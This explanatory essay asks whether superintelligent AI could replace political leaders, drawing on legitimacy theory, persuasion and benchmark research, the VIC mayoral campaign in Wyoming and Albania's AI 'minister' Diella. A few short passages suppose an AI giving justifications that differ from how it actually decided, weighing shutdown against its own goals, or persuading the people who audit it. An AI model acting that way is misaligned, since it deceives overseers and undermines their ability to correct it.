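# Could superintelligent AI replace political leaders, and do political norms rule it out?

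## What it would mean to automate political leadership

Automating political leadership means having AI systems do the work of presidents, ministers, mayors and legislators, or hold those offices themselves. Interest in the idea has grown with the prospect of superintelligent AI, which would outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and persuasion. If such a system could weigh evidence, plan and argue better than any politician, any argument for leaving government to politicians would need a basis other than their ability.

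No system in late 2026 fits that definition, and specialists disagree sharply over how soon one will. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) collects warnings from researchers who think one may come as soon as 2027, but adds that most people in the same circle still place the most extreme risks a few years away. Much of the latest alarm stems from a report of 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded, based on scores on well-specified tests, that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Most of the political questions don't depend on the date, and weaker systems already raise some of them.

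### The tasks of a leader

In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman thinks that people who propose elected chatbots underestimate the job. A chatbot might manage to answer constituents, draft bills and cast votes, but an elected official also strikes compromises with other officials, manages staff, sits on committees, campaigns for re-election, attends ceremonies and meets people with requests. Lechterman finds it conceivable that an advanced AI agent could do all this better than most humans. But some of these duties require ability, while others only count when the right person performs them, and this difference matters a great deal for automation.

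Of a political leader's tasks, judging evidence comes closest to depending on skill alone. Whether a flood barrier will hold or an intelligence report is credible doesn't depend on who makes the judgment. Persuading and bargaining also take skill, but they depend partly on who is doing them. A negotiator in coalition talks needs to read the other party, but an offer of a ministry is worth something only if the person making it can deliver. A wartime leader who asks for sacrifice relies on eloquence, but also on being the leader and having something to lose like everyone else.

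Commanding officials depends far more on position. A civil servant carries out an instruction because it comes from the minister, and would treat the same words from a cleverer outsider as advice. Ceremony depends almost entirely on position. When the West German chancellor Willy Brandt knelt at the memorial to the Warsaw Ghetto uprising in 1970, the gesture mattered because he was the head of the German government. Answering for results also depends on position, since the public wants an answer from whoever had the power to decide otherwise. These tasks require "standing", meaning a recognised position from which words count as an order, a promise or an apology.

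Setting goals is the hard part to automate. A very capable system could work out which goals are feasible, which of them conflict and what trade-offs each involves, but that would not settle which to choose. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no established science tells anyone what a society should optimize for, and that a single measure of success grossly simplifies social life. They also think automation suits factories and logistics better than systems in which human agency matters. A superintelligence might reason better about values as well as facts, and anyone who believes that reasoning can discover moral truths should take this possibility seriously. But if goals are partly something a people decides for itself, even a brilliant answer from a superintelligence would not replace that decision.

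### Holding the office and making the decisions

People use "AI leader" for two different arrangements. Under formal replacement, an AI holds a political office or the legal powers of one. Albania's AI minister, Diella, is an example, at least by title. Under de facto automation, a human holds the office but an AI makes the decisions.

People have often held political office while others made the decisions, without anyone abolishing the office. Louis XIV became king of France in 1643 at the age of four, and his mother governed as regent. British monarchs still give royal assent to bills passed by Parliament, but none has refused it since 1708.

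The line between taking advice and de facto automation is hard to draw. A useful test is whether a minister would have noticed a bad recommendation and could have done something else instead. This is a better test than how often the minister overrules the machine, because a minister who approves 99 recommendations out of 100 may have read them all and agreed, or may have read none. Even a conscientious minister would struggle to pass the test with a superintelligent adviser, which by definition reasons better than the person checking it.

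### Four questions in one

"Could AI replace political leaders?" can mean any of these:

- Capability: could an AI do the work?
- Law: do constitutions and statutes allow an AI to hold the office, or allow a leader to hand decisions to one?
- Acceptance: would people go along with it?
- Justification: would it be right?

The answers to these questions often differ for human rulers. The four-year-old Louis was lawfully king but could not govern. The American constitution bars even a gifted 34-year-old from the presidency. A strongman can be popular without having any right to rule. An AI's test scores therefore cannot establish that its rule would be lawful, nor can majority support in a survey establish that it would be right. Each question also has to be answered separately for formal replacement and de facto automation, because a constitution that requires ministers to be human may not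 address a human minister who always follows a machine.

### Legitimacy, accountability, delegation and norms

Legitimacy is the right to rule, which gives citizens reason to accept decisions they dislike. Someone who voted against the government and hates its new tax still has reason to pay if the government came to power fairly. Perceived legitimacy is whether citizens believe that a ruler or decision is legitimate, and surveys can measure it. If the losers of a fair election wrongly believe it was stolen, the winner is legitimate but has less perceived legitimacy. A ruler who controls the press may have perceived legitimacy without the right to rule. According to Lechterman, contemporary philosophers tend to agree that a well-functioning democracy is the most legitimate way to make binding decisions, but disagree about why.

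Political scientists also sort legitimacy by where it comes from. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput. Suppose a town council closes a library. The decision's input legitimacy comes from the residents, who elected the councillors and had a chance to object. Its throughput legitimacy comes from how the council decided. The council published its papers, met in the open and kept a councillor with a stake in the site out of the vote. Its output legitimacy depends on whether the closure served the town, for example because the savings kept a care home open.

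A superintelligence would be strongest on output legitimacy. On throughput legitimacy, it could keep flawless records but still give reasons that no councillor could follow. It would have no input legitimacy if engineers simply installed it. Whether it would have any is less obvious if voters chose it in a fair election and could later remove it.

Accountability is the duty of a power-holder to disclose and justify decisions and to face consequences for them. For example, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982. An AI could disclose and justify its decisions at any length, although a fluent justification might not match the process that produced the decision. A parliament could switch the system off, which would remove a bad ruler much as dismissal does. The prospect of being switched off might also restrain the system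 beforehand, as fear of defeat restrains a politician, but that depends on what the system is trying to achieve and whether being switched off would interfere with it.

Accountability matters because politics depends on delegation. A principal, such as voters or a parliament, hands decisions to an agent and tries to keep control of it. The agent usually knows more than the principal and may want something different, which is known as the principal-agent problem. For example, a defence minister deciding whether to buy a fighter jet gets the cost estimate from officers who want the jet. Principals protect themselves by choosing agents carefully, demanding reports, rewarding good work and dismissing people for bad work, but nearly all of this requires them to tell good work from bad. The knowledge gap would be wider with a superintelligent agent than with any human one, and voters would also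 have to worry that the company that built the system might have its own aims.

A political norm is a shared expectation about who may rule and how, whether or not any law contains it. Until 1940 no American president won a third term, although no law prevented it. Franklin Roosevelt won one that year, with war under way in Europe, and in 1951 the Twenty-second Amendment made the two-term limit law. So a norm can hold for generations, give way in an emergency and later return as law. The expectation that leaders will be human is unusual because until recently hardly anyone had reason to state it, which makes it difficult to know how firmly people hold it.

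### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Of a leader's tasks, persuasion has the best experimental evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and could win £1,000.

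The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. They beat professional fundraising canvassers by 5.9 points and random laypeople by 8.2. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, but listeners were bad at telling true claims from false ones. Their sense that the persuader had made things up had almost no relation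 to the share of claims that were inaccurate. When the researchers went back to participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had disappeared.

For political leadership, the most important detail is that nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can argue, but very little evidence about how citizens would respond to a request for sacrifice that they knew came from a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test politicians, and they allow that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more face to face. But they also cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Either way, Lechterman's prediction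 that elected chatbots would lack capacities for persuasion and judgment "for the foreseeable future" has held up poorly on persuasion, though better on judgment.

The best-known yardstick for longer pieces of work is METR's time horizon. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given probability, usually one half. METR hires skilled professionals to time the tasks, runs each agent on them repeatedly, and fits a logistic curve of success against human time. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

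$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the probability is exactly one half. This is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was hit-and-miss on the rest.

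In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. By May 2026 the models had become too capable for the test. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Equal multiplications of the time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

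None of these tests measures political work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can check whether the agent succeeded. METR warns that most jobs involve other people and have no automatic score, and that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work holistically. A cabinet minister's work is very different from these tasks, because the minister inherits decades of context, every move changes what other people do next, and the results may take years to show.

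Newer results support the same conclusion, though with some change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, is about automating AI research, but part of it is more relevant to judgment. According to an MIT Technology Review account relayed by Newsroom America in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff had models design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

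OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the share of its two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. TechRadar, in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, reports rates of 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analysis, but continuing trouble with research judgment and planning experiments. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from this kind of workplace data that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI does in messy real work, and that the gap is widening. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's newest model as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems and then misreads what the user wanted. A minister with the same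 profile would soon lose office, though this description is one reviewer's impression of a new release.

On this evidence, AI argues better than people in text, but its judgment is unreliable. None of these studies covers bargaining in a coalition or running a ministry. But OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, so AI's weaknesses in November 2026 are a poor guide to a superintelligence's limits.

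### The argument in steps

The case that AI could take over political leadership without taking office runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence could do the skilled tasks of leadership better than any human. Benchmarks, workplace data and persuasion experiments bear on this step, and so far only on fragments of it.
2. Leadership also requires standing, which skill does not confer. Constitutional law bears on this step, and so do philosophical arguments about legitimacy, among them the thought experiment of a perfect machine ruler.
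3. Laws and norms about standing mostly concern who holds the office, so the office may well stay human. Attempts to put AI on a ballot or in a cabinet test this step, as do surveys of what citizens would accept.
4. A leader who wants good results, or wants to beat a rival, has reason to follow advice that is better than his or her own judgment. Decisions may therefore move to the machine while a human keeps the office. The relevant evidence is how governments use AI to draft and advise, and how often officials overrule it.

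The claim about skill is close to true by definition, since a superintelligence is an AI that outperforms people at this sort of work. It is still unclear whether anyone will build one, and whether choosing a society's goals is a skill at all. The claim about standing looks solid, since skill alone doesn't give an AI the standing to hold office, but legislatures can change who has standing. They once kept women out of office and later let them in, and a determined legislature could write a law admitting a machine.

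The step from holding office to making decisions is the most doubtful part. Ministers follow their medical advisers and still govern, so taking good advice need not mean being ruled by the adviser. People who expect a human leader presumably expect that person to make the decisions. If so, de facto automation breaks the norm as much as giving an AI a cabinet post would, but fewer people can see it happen. Enforcing the norm would then fall largely to the leader, who has to judge when to stop following the AI, even though it may be more persuasive than anyone else the leader talks to. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry that an AI system with the wrong objectives could win over the people who audit it.

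## AI systems as election candidates: VIC in Cheyenne and others

Since 2017, campaigners in at least six countries have offered voters an AI system as a candidate for public office. Whenever such a campaign reached the ballot, the legal candidate was a human who promised to follow the AI. The best-documented example is Victor Miller, a library worker who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, in 2024.

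### How VIC was supposed to govern

Miller used OpenAI's GPT-4 to build a chatbot named VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen). Wolfson (2024) reported in *Meet VIC, Wyoming's First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor* that VIC would make all the decisions of the mayor's office. Miller would be its "meat avatar", the human body that the law and the job required. In The Hill's *Wyoming mayoral candidate wants AI to run the city*, Miller says that to decide a vote, VIC would take in the supporting documents, people's concerns and what it knew about Cheyenne, then answer yes or no, and he would "pull the lever for it". According to NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election*, VIC would also sign or veto legislation, and Miller would attend ceremonies.

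Miller thus kept the tasks that depend on standing and gave VIC those that depend on judgment, along with the choice of goals. When Thier (2024), in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*, asked about VIC's politics, Miller shrugged and described a mainstream OpenAI model that was pragmatic, centrist and probably a little left-leaning. Miller, a libertarian, was offering to carry out the decisions of a system whose politics neither he nor Cheyenne's voters had chosen.

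His motives had more to do with politicians than with AI. He had recently struggled to get public records from the state, and he compared trusting human politicians to believing in Santa Claus. He didn't run on his own judgment because he thought he was as much part of the problem as they were.

### The dispute over the ballot

On 10 June 2024 Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, wrote to Cheyenne's city clerk, Kristina Jones, asking her to reject the application. He argued that a candidate must be a "qualified elector", which means a real person, and that "VIC" was a fake name where a qualified elector's name belonged (Powell Tribune, *Can voters elect an AI for mayor*). Gray accepted that Miller was himself a qualified elector (Cowboy State Daily, *Chuck Gray Wants To Shut Down Wyoming's First AI Candidate*, 2024).

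Jones refused. According to *Wyoming Voters Deserve Better Than The Circus In Cheyenne* (Lange, 2024), a column hostile to the campaign, she didn't dispute the other official's view that a bot cannot run. She argued that the real candidate was Miller, who could.

On 5 July, the county clerk, Debra Lee, decided that the ballot would list Victor Miller, not VIC. Wyoming may let candidates appear under the name by which people generally know them. But Lee (2024), in her *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, pointed out that Miller had said in countless interviews that he and VIC were distinct, so "VIC" could not be his name. VIC could not run in its own right because it was not a registered voter.

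OpenAI cut off VIC's access in June, saying its terms did not allow political campaigning. Miller said he would switch to Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, but he rebuilt the bot on OpenAI's service instead. Thier found "VIC 2.0" still running in August.

In the primary on 20 August, Miller received 327 of 11,036 votes, or 3%. The mayor, Patrick Collins, received 6,286, or 57%. Miller came fourth of six, according to GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election*, and only the top two advanced to the November election, which Collins won.

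### Miller's second attempt

Miller conceded and announced a Rational Governance Alliance to develop ways for AI to make the decisions of public office while humans served as "the legal and physical intermediaries". In May 2026 he and his nephew, Landon Miller, sought office as meat avatars. *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (McFarland, 2026) reports that Landon registered for a seat on Cheyenne's city council without trouble. Victor applied to enter the Republican primary for the United States Senate under the single name "Victor". Gray's office rejected the application and told him to resubmit it and make clear that he was a qualified elector and not a bot.

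Miller went to federal court instead. He argued that people generally knew him as Victor, that the First Amendment protected his choice of ballot name as political expression, and that Gray had asked no other candidate to confirm that they were a person. On 29 May the court refused him a temporary restraining order, finding that he was unlikely to win on the merits, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026). Wyoming Public Media's *Judge denies Wyoming AI candidate* (2026) reports that Judge Alan Johnson dismissed the case without prejudice on 22 September, so Miller can file again. Landon lost the council race to Maren Kallas in November, according to Shortgo's *Cheyenne election results* (2026).

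The uncle and the nephew both promised to obey an AI, but Wyoming registered only one of them because their paperwork differed. Gray announced that he would not let AI take advantage of the electoral system, yet his objection applied only to the name on a form. Anyone who used a full legal name could still make Miller's pledge and run.

### Other candidates and what the votes show

| Campaign | Legal candidate | Result |
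|---|---|---|
| SAM, New Zealand, launched 2017 | None | Never stood, though its developers had aimed for the 2020 election |
| Alisa, Russian presidency, 2018 | None | Tens of thousands of online endorsements, but no place on the ballot |
| "AI mayor", Tama, Japan, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | 4,013 votes, about 9%, third of three |
| Synthetic Party, Denmark, 2022 | None | About a dozen signatures shortly before the election, of roughly 20,000 needed |
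| AI Steve, Brighton Pavilion, UK, 2024 | Steve Endacott | 179 votes, about 0.3% |
| VIC, Cheyenne, US, 2024 | Victor Miller | 327 votes, 3%, fourth of six |

These campaigns made different claims about their AI systems. SAM's developers in Wellington wanted a politician that would reflect what New Zealanders told it. Supporters of Alisa, the voice assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex, put it forward as a rational alternative to Vladimir Putin. Endacott, a businessman, proposed to represent AI Steve's positions in Parliament after local people had checked them.

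The Danish artists behind the Synthetic Party cared more about who gets represented than about good decisions. They trained a chatbot, Leader Lars, on texts that Danish fringe parties had written since 1970, and offered it as a way to represent the roughly one-fifth of Danes who don't vote. Leader Lars would represent that whole group, whereas the physicist César Hidalgo has proposed a personal bot for each citizen.

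Japan has the most persistent campaign. Matsuda's run in Tama led to a small AI Party, founded in 2019, which claims to leave all its policy-making to AI. Its "AI Mayor" came 17th of 56 in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, and its candidates lost two more local races in March 2025. Its one win came in March 2024, when its nominee Tsukasa Yuji took a seat on the assembly of Kosaka, a small town in the north. The win shows that a party with this programme can get someone into office, but it is weak evidence of demand for government by AI, because a candidate in a town of that size can win on personal acquaintance.

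Gray concluded from the Cheyenne result that "the AI bot message did not resonate with voters". That is fair in that 97% of voters picked someone else. But the ballot listed Victor Miller's name and not the AI's, so anyone who had missed the news wouldn't have known that an AI was involved, and some of Miller's 327 voters may just have disliked the mayor. Miller told Thier that most of them must have been real supporters because he had only a handful of family and friends.

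Voters who did like the idea also had to trust an unknown library worker to keep his promise. A vote records only a first choice, so someone who would have accepted VIC but preferred Collins is counted the same as someone appalled by it. A candidate's share also depends on the number of rivals, which may partly explain why Matsuda's share in a three-way race was three times Miller's in a field of six.

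The systems were also weak. VIC was a 2024 chatbot with no record of governing anything, and a sensible voter could reject it without objecting to AI rule in principle. Surveys find more openness to AI politicians than these results would suggest. A better test would be for an established politician to run on a promise to follow a system with a good public record, and none of these campaigns came close to that.

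### Why office is reserved for people

Wyoming allows only qualified electors to be candidates, and it defines a qualified elector as an adult citizen who lives in the state. Software has no age, citizenship or residence. The federal constitution also requires a senator to be at least 30, to have been a citizen for nine years and to live in the state they represent. Wyoming cannot waive these requirements, so its legislature could not make an AI eligible for the Senate even if it wanted to.

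The people who wrote such rules wanted to keep out children, foreigners and outsiders, and excluded machines without thinking about them. But part of their reasoning, that people who make laws should have to live under them, also applies to machines. A mayor pays the city's taxes, drinks its water and can go to prison for taking a bribe, and it is hard to see what the equivalents would be for a chatbot.

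Legal personhood would not be enough to make an AI eligible for office. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, make contracts and sue, but they can't vote or hold office. In 2010 Murray Hill Inc., a public relations firm in Maryland, announced that it was running for Congress to mock a Supreme Court ruling on corporate political spending. Election officials refused to register it as a voter.

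Some American states have ruled out even this lesser status. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals and inanimate objects, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising it. These laws change little for elections, because an AI already fails the citizenship and residence requirements. They do stop an AI from first gaining a company's rights and then arguing for political rights, but a human official can still do whatever an AI recommends.

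A human candidate who promises to follow a chatbot can get on the ballot because election officials check a candidate's age, citizenship and address, and it isn't their job to check how the candidate will make decisions. Voters already elect people who promise to follow a party line or the teaching of a church. American officials who tried to bar candidates for promising to follow a chatbot would also face First Amendment objections. In *Bond v. Floyd* (1966), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's legislature could not refuse to seat Julian Bond, an elected member, because of his statements against the Vietnam War.

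Miller makes a similar argument in Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026). He says that Gray cannot exclude a candidate because of his views, and calls the meat avatar system "bulletproof". The system is probably a reliable way onto the ballot if the candidate fills in the form properly, but it is a much less reliable way of governing.

### Whether a stand-in can bind himself

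Most democracies leave representatives free to vote as they think best, whatever they promised. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a member of Parliament owed them his judgment as well as his industry. The French constitution voids any binding mandate. Under Germany's, members of the Bundestag are not bound by orders or instructions and answer only to their conscience. The US constitution has no such clause, but in *Cook v. Gralike* (2001) the Supreme Court struck down a Missouri law that labelled members of Congress on the ballot if they had ignored voters' instructions on term limits.

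So a legislator's promise to obey an AI has political force but no legal force. A mayor faces a further difficulty, because American courts generally hold that officials cannot delegate discretion that the law gives them personally. If Miller had vetoed an ordinance and admitted that he had never considered it himself, someone could have challenged the veto. He could have avoided the problem by reading VIC's recommendation, declaring that he agreed and signing, since a court could rarely establish that he didn't agree.

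Miller's pledge resembles party discipline. Members of parliament routinely vote as their party tells them, on bills they haven't read, and few people conclude that they have stopped being representatives. But voters can also punish party leaders, and a member can rebel when the party goes badly wrong, whereas Miller's pledge was attractive only if he would never rebel.

Suppose VIC had misread a table of call-out times and recommended closing a fire station to balance the budget. If Miller signed, the law would treat the decision as his, but he could tell angry residents that he had done what he promised. If he refused, he would break his pledge and show that the final judgment had always been his. Nobody could sue him for breaking the pledge, and voters would have to wait for the next election to respond. He could instead have promised to obey VIC except when it was obviously wrong, which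 most people would find more sensible. But VIC would then be an adviser, and voters would need to know how good Miller was at spotting its mistakes.

A stand-in can also cheat without openly disobeying VIC. Miller would have chosen which documents VIC read and how to word the questions, and a chatbot can give a different answer if someone rewords or repeats a question. A mayor who wanted a particular result could keep asking until he got it, then present it as the machine's impartial view. Publishing every prompt and answer would make this harder, if people read them.

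Miller's version of de facto automation was better than most in that he announced it before the election, so anyone who followed the campaign could vote on it. A leader who quietly adopts a machine's decisions gives voters no such choice. A win would have given the arrangement some input legitimacy, though it is less clear exactly what voters would have approved.

OpenAI withdrew the model in the middle of the campaign. If it had done so after Miller won, Cheyenne would have had a mayor who had promised not to use his own judgment but no longer had the model to make decisions for him. Miller quickly replaced the model, but this created another problem because he alone decided that VIC 2.0 was the same candidate as VIC. A provider can also change a model without any dispute. OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, about four months into the term Miller was seeking, so for most of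 the four-year term the city would have been governed by a model that did not exist when people voted.

Miller has since worked on a custom AI, which makes him less dependent on OpenAI but gives more power to whoever builds and adjusts the system. If a superintelligence took VIC's place, choosing the model and deciding when to replace it could matter more than choosing the mayor, and Miller's scheme gave voters no say in those decisions about the model.

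## Albania's AI minister, Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his cabinet would include Diella, an AI system he called the world's first AI minister. Diella appeared as an animated figure with the face and voice of a well-known actor, and Rama promised that it would decide who wins government contracts. By November 2026 it was helping Albanians to obtain official documents, but there was no public evidence that it had awarded a contract. The Constitutional Court had also found that nobody had legally made it a minister.

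### From online assistant to cabinet

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, started as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for certificates, permits and other state services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the site, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). The government dates Diella's creation to 12 January 2025.

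That summer Rama publicly raised the idea of a digital minister and even an AI prime minister. On 11 September, four months after winning a fourth term, he told a Socialist Party assembly in Tirana that decisions on tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for public contracts, would move from the ministries "into the hands of Diella". bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) reports that he said the transfer would be gradual and the result "100% incorruptible".

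A week later the avatar appeared on a large screen in parliament. Rama explained that he had to give it his own speaking time because the president's decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities (Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*). In a scripted speech, the avatar complained that some people called it unconstitutional because it was not human, and assured members that it was there to help people, not to replace them (Channels TV's *‘I’m Not Here To Replace People,’ Albania’s AI Minister Speaks To Parliament*).

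Rama presented a new version of Diella on 31 October 2026. It handles spoken requests for 19 e-Albania services, according to Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama*. A citizen says what document they need, and the system finds the service and helps fill in the form.

### What Diella has been shown to do

The government's figures all concern this kind of work. In a mid-November video message delivered by the avatar, the government claims more than 3 million interactions since the launch, about 20,000 a day with the new version, and help with issuing more than 160,000 electronically stamped documents. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces the message. These figures come from the system's promoters, but they are plausible for a busy government website. People who struggle with online forms may well find the system useful.

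The video marked a reform that centralises public purchasing. In it, the avatar said its job was "to contribute" to transforming procurement, although Rama had said fourteen months earlier that it would make the decisions.

Independent observers have found no sign that Diella makes decisions on its own. In February 2026 the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that there was no public evidence of Diella having become an autonomous decision-maker. In May, Brojka (2026) wrote in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the campaign group European Movement Albania, that she understood AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement. If she is right, Diella may never handle a tender. She also called Rama's announcement political communication bordering on PR.

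The government counts the documents Diella stamps, so it would surely have publicised the first contract that AI had protected from corruption, although officials may already use AI on tenders without saying so. Diella has received foreign recognition even without such a contract. Shehu reports that in February 2026 the World Governments Summit in Dubai chose Diella from more than 1,500 entries for an award for forward-looking government.

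Some Albanian commentators think Rama has lowered his ambitions. In *Kryeministri po e kupton çfarë është Diella* ("The prime minister is understanding what Diella is"), an opinion column online by 31 October 2026, Gëllçi says it is good news that Rama finally seems to understand what he has.

### Whether Diella is legally a minister

Under Albania's constitution, a minister must be eligible to stand for parliament, which means being an adult citizen. Software does not meet this requirement, as was also the case in Wyoming. The president appoints ministers on the prime minister's proposal, parliament reviews the appointment, and each minister runs a field of government on their own responsibility.

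President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September 2025 named Rama as prime minister, and his decree of 15 September named the rest of the cabinet. Both also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister of artificial intelligence, Diella". Begaj never tried to appoint Diella itself, and the decrees gave it no powers or duties.

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those clauses. They argued that the president had invented a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. They said this violated the separation of powers and bypassed the rules for appointing ministers.

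The Court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) sets them out:

- The Court can review general rules in the abstract, but these clauses addressed one person, Rama, and did not by themselves create any power or institution.
- The Court can settle disputes between state institutions over their powers, but the members had not shown that anyone had taken a power belonging to them.
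- The Court can check whether an office-holder is eligible, but nobody had appointed Diella to an office.

*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the part of the judgment on eligibility. The judges describe the virtual minister as a program that has no legal capacity and cannot act independently, and conclude that the rules on who may hold office don't apply to it.

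So no court has ruled on the merits of the opposition's case. The decrees stand, but the judges did not approve of an AI minister, and their reasons leave very little room for one. Under that reasoning, a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official, and the official stays responsible for how they use the tool. Public bodies that use AI also need a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone tampers with its data.

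Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they thought the Court should have decided the merits, because a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They rejected the view that presenting Diella as a minister was only a matter of image. Another judge agreed with the result but thought the first reason was enough, and worried that the extra reasoning could hinder later cases.

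Oddly, under the majority's reasoning, the eligibility rules would have barred a 17-year-old if Begaj's decree had made one a minister, but they don't apply to a program because it isn't a person. This does no harm while Diella has no powers. The dissenters focused on what the public sees, which is a government that calls the system a minister and presents it to parliament as one. A firm that loses a contract because of a decision by "Minister Diella" might not realise that, in law, an official made that decision and has to answer for it.

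### One tender from start to finish

Suppose the government has kept Rama's promise and the health ministry wants to buy 200 hospital beds. No detailed procedure for such a tender is public, so a bidder would have to work out the procedure from the procurement law, the Court's ruling and Rama's speeches.

Officials at the ministry would start by describing the beds and writing the criteria for choosing a supplier. Amendments made in 2024 to the procurement law let AI help draft these documents. This stage is already a good opportunity to rig the tender. If the criteria require delivery within ten days and only one firm has 200 beds in its warehouse, that firm will win, even if a machine scores every bid with perfect fairness.

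The bidders would supply prices and specifications. A model trained to judge bids would also need records of past tenders, and Brojka finds several problems with these. Many older records aren't digital. Some come from tenders that investigators have flagged for corruption, and someone would have to remove them. The amendments don't mention the data protection law, so it is unclear how firms' confidential information would reach the company that builds the model, or what that company could do with it.

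AKSHI would probably buy the system, but the supplier is unknown. The amendments do not specify how the state would choose the system, who would monitor it or which institution would be liable for its mistakes. Brojka put questions to AKSHI but had received no reply when her paper came out.

Brojka lists four permitted uses of AI in the amended law, and choosing the winner of a tender is not among them. AI may help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions and standing lists of approved suppliers, assist the complaints system, and monitor how a supplier carries out a contract. Under the Court's ruling, the official named in the law would still have to decide who wins and sign the decision. Rama wanted to take decisions out of the ministries altogether, but Parliament would have to pass a law giving the power to someone else, because a decree or new software could not transfer it.

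A losing bidder could complain to the ministry and to the Public Procurement Commission, which reviews such disputes, and then go to the administrative courts. The amendments allow AI to freeze a tender when a complaint arrives and unfreeze it after the response. To show that the system had misjudged its bid, the bidder would need the scores, the model's instructions and the exact version that ran, and ideally an independent expert to run the bids again. The government hasn't explained whether it would release any of this material, and without it the bidder would have little evidence for an appeal.

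### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime ordered precautionary measures, including house arrest, against senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind the anti-corruption minister Diella. Special prosecutors suspect them of corruption and abuse of office. According to Shehu, the case reportedly concerns irregularities in tenders for digital infrastructure and services.

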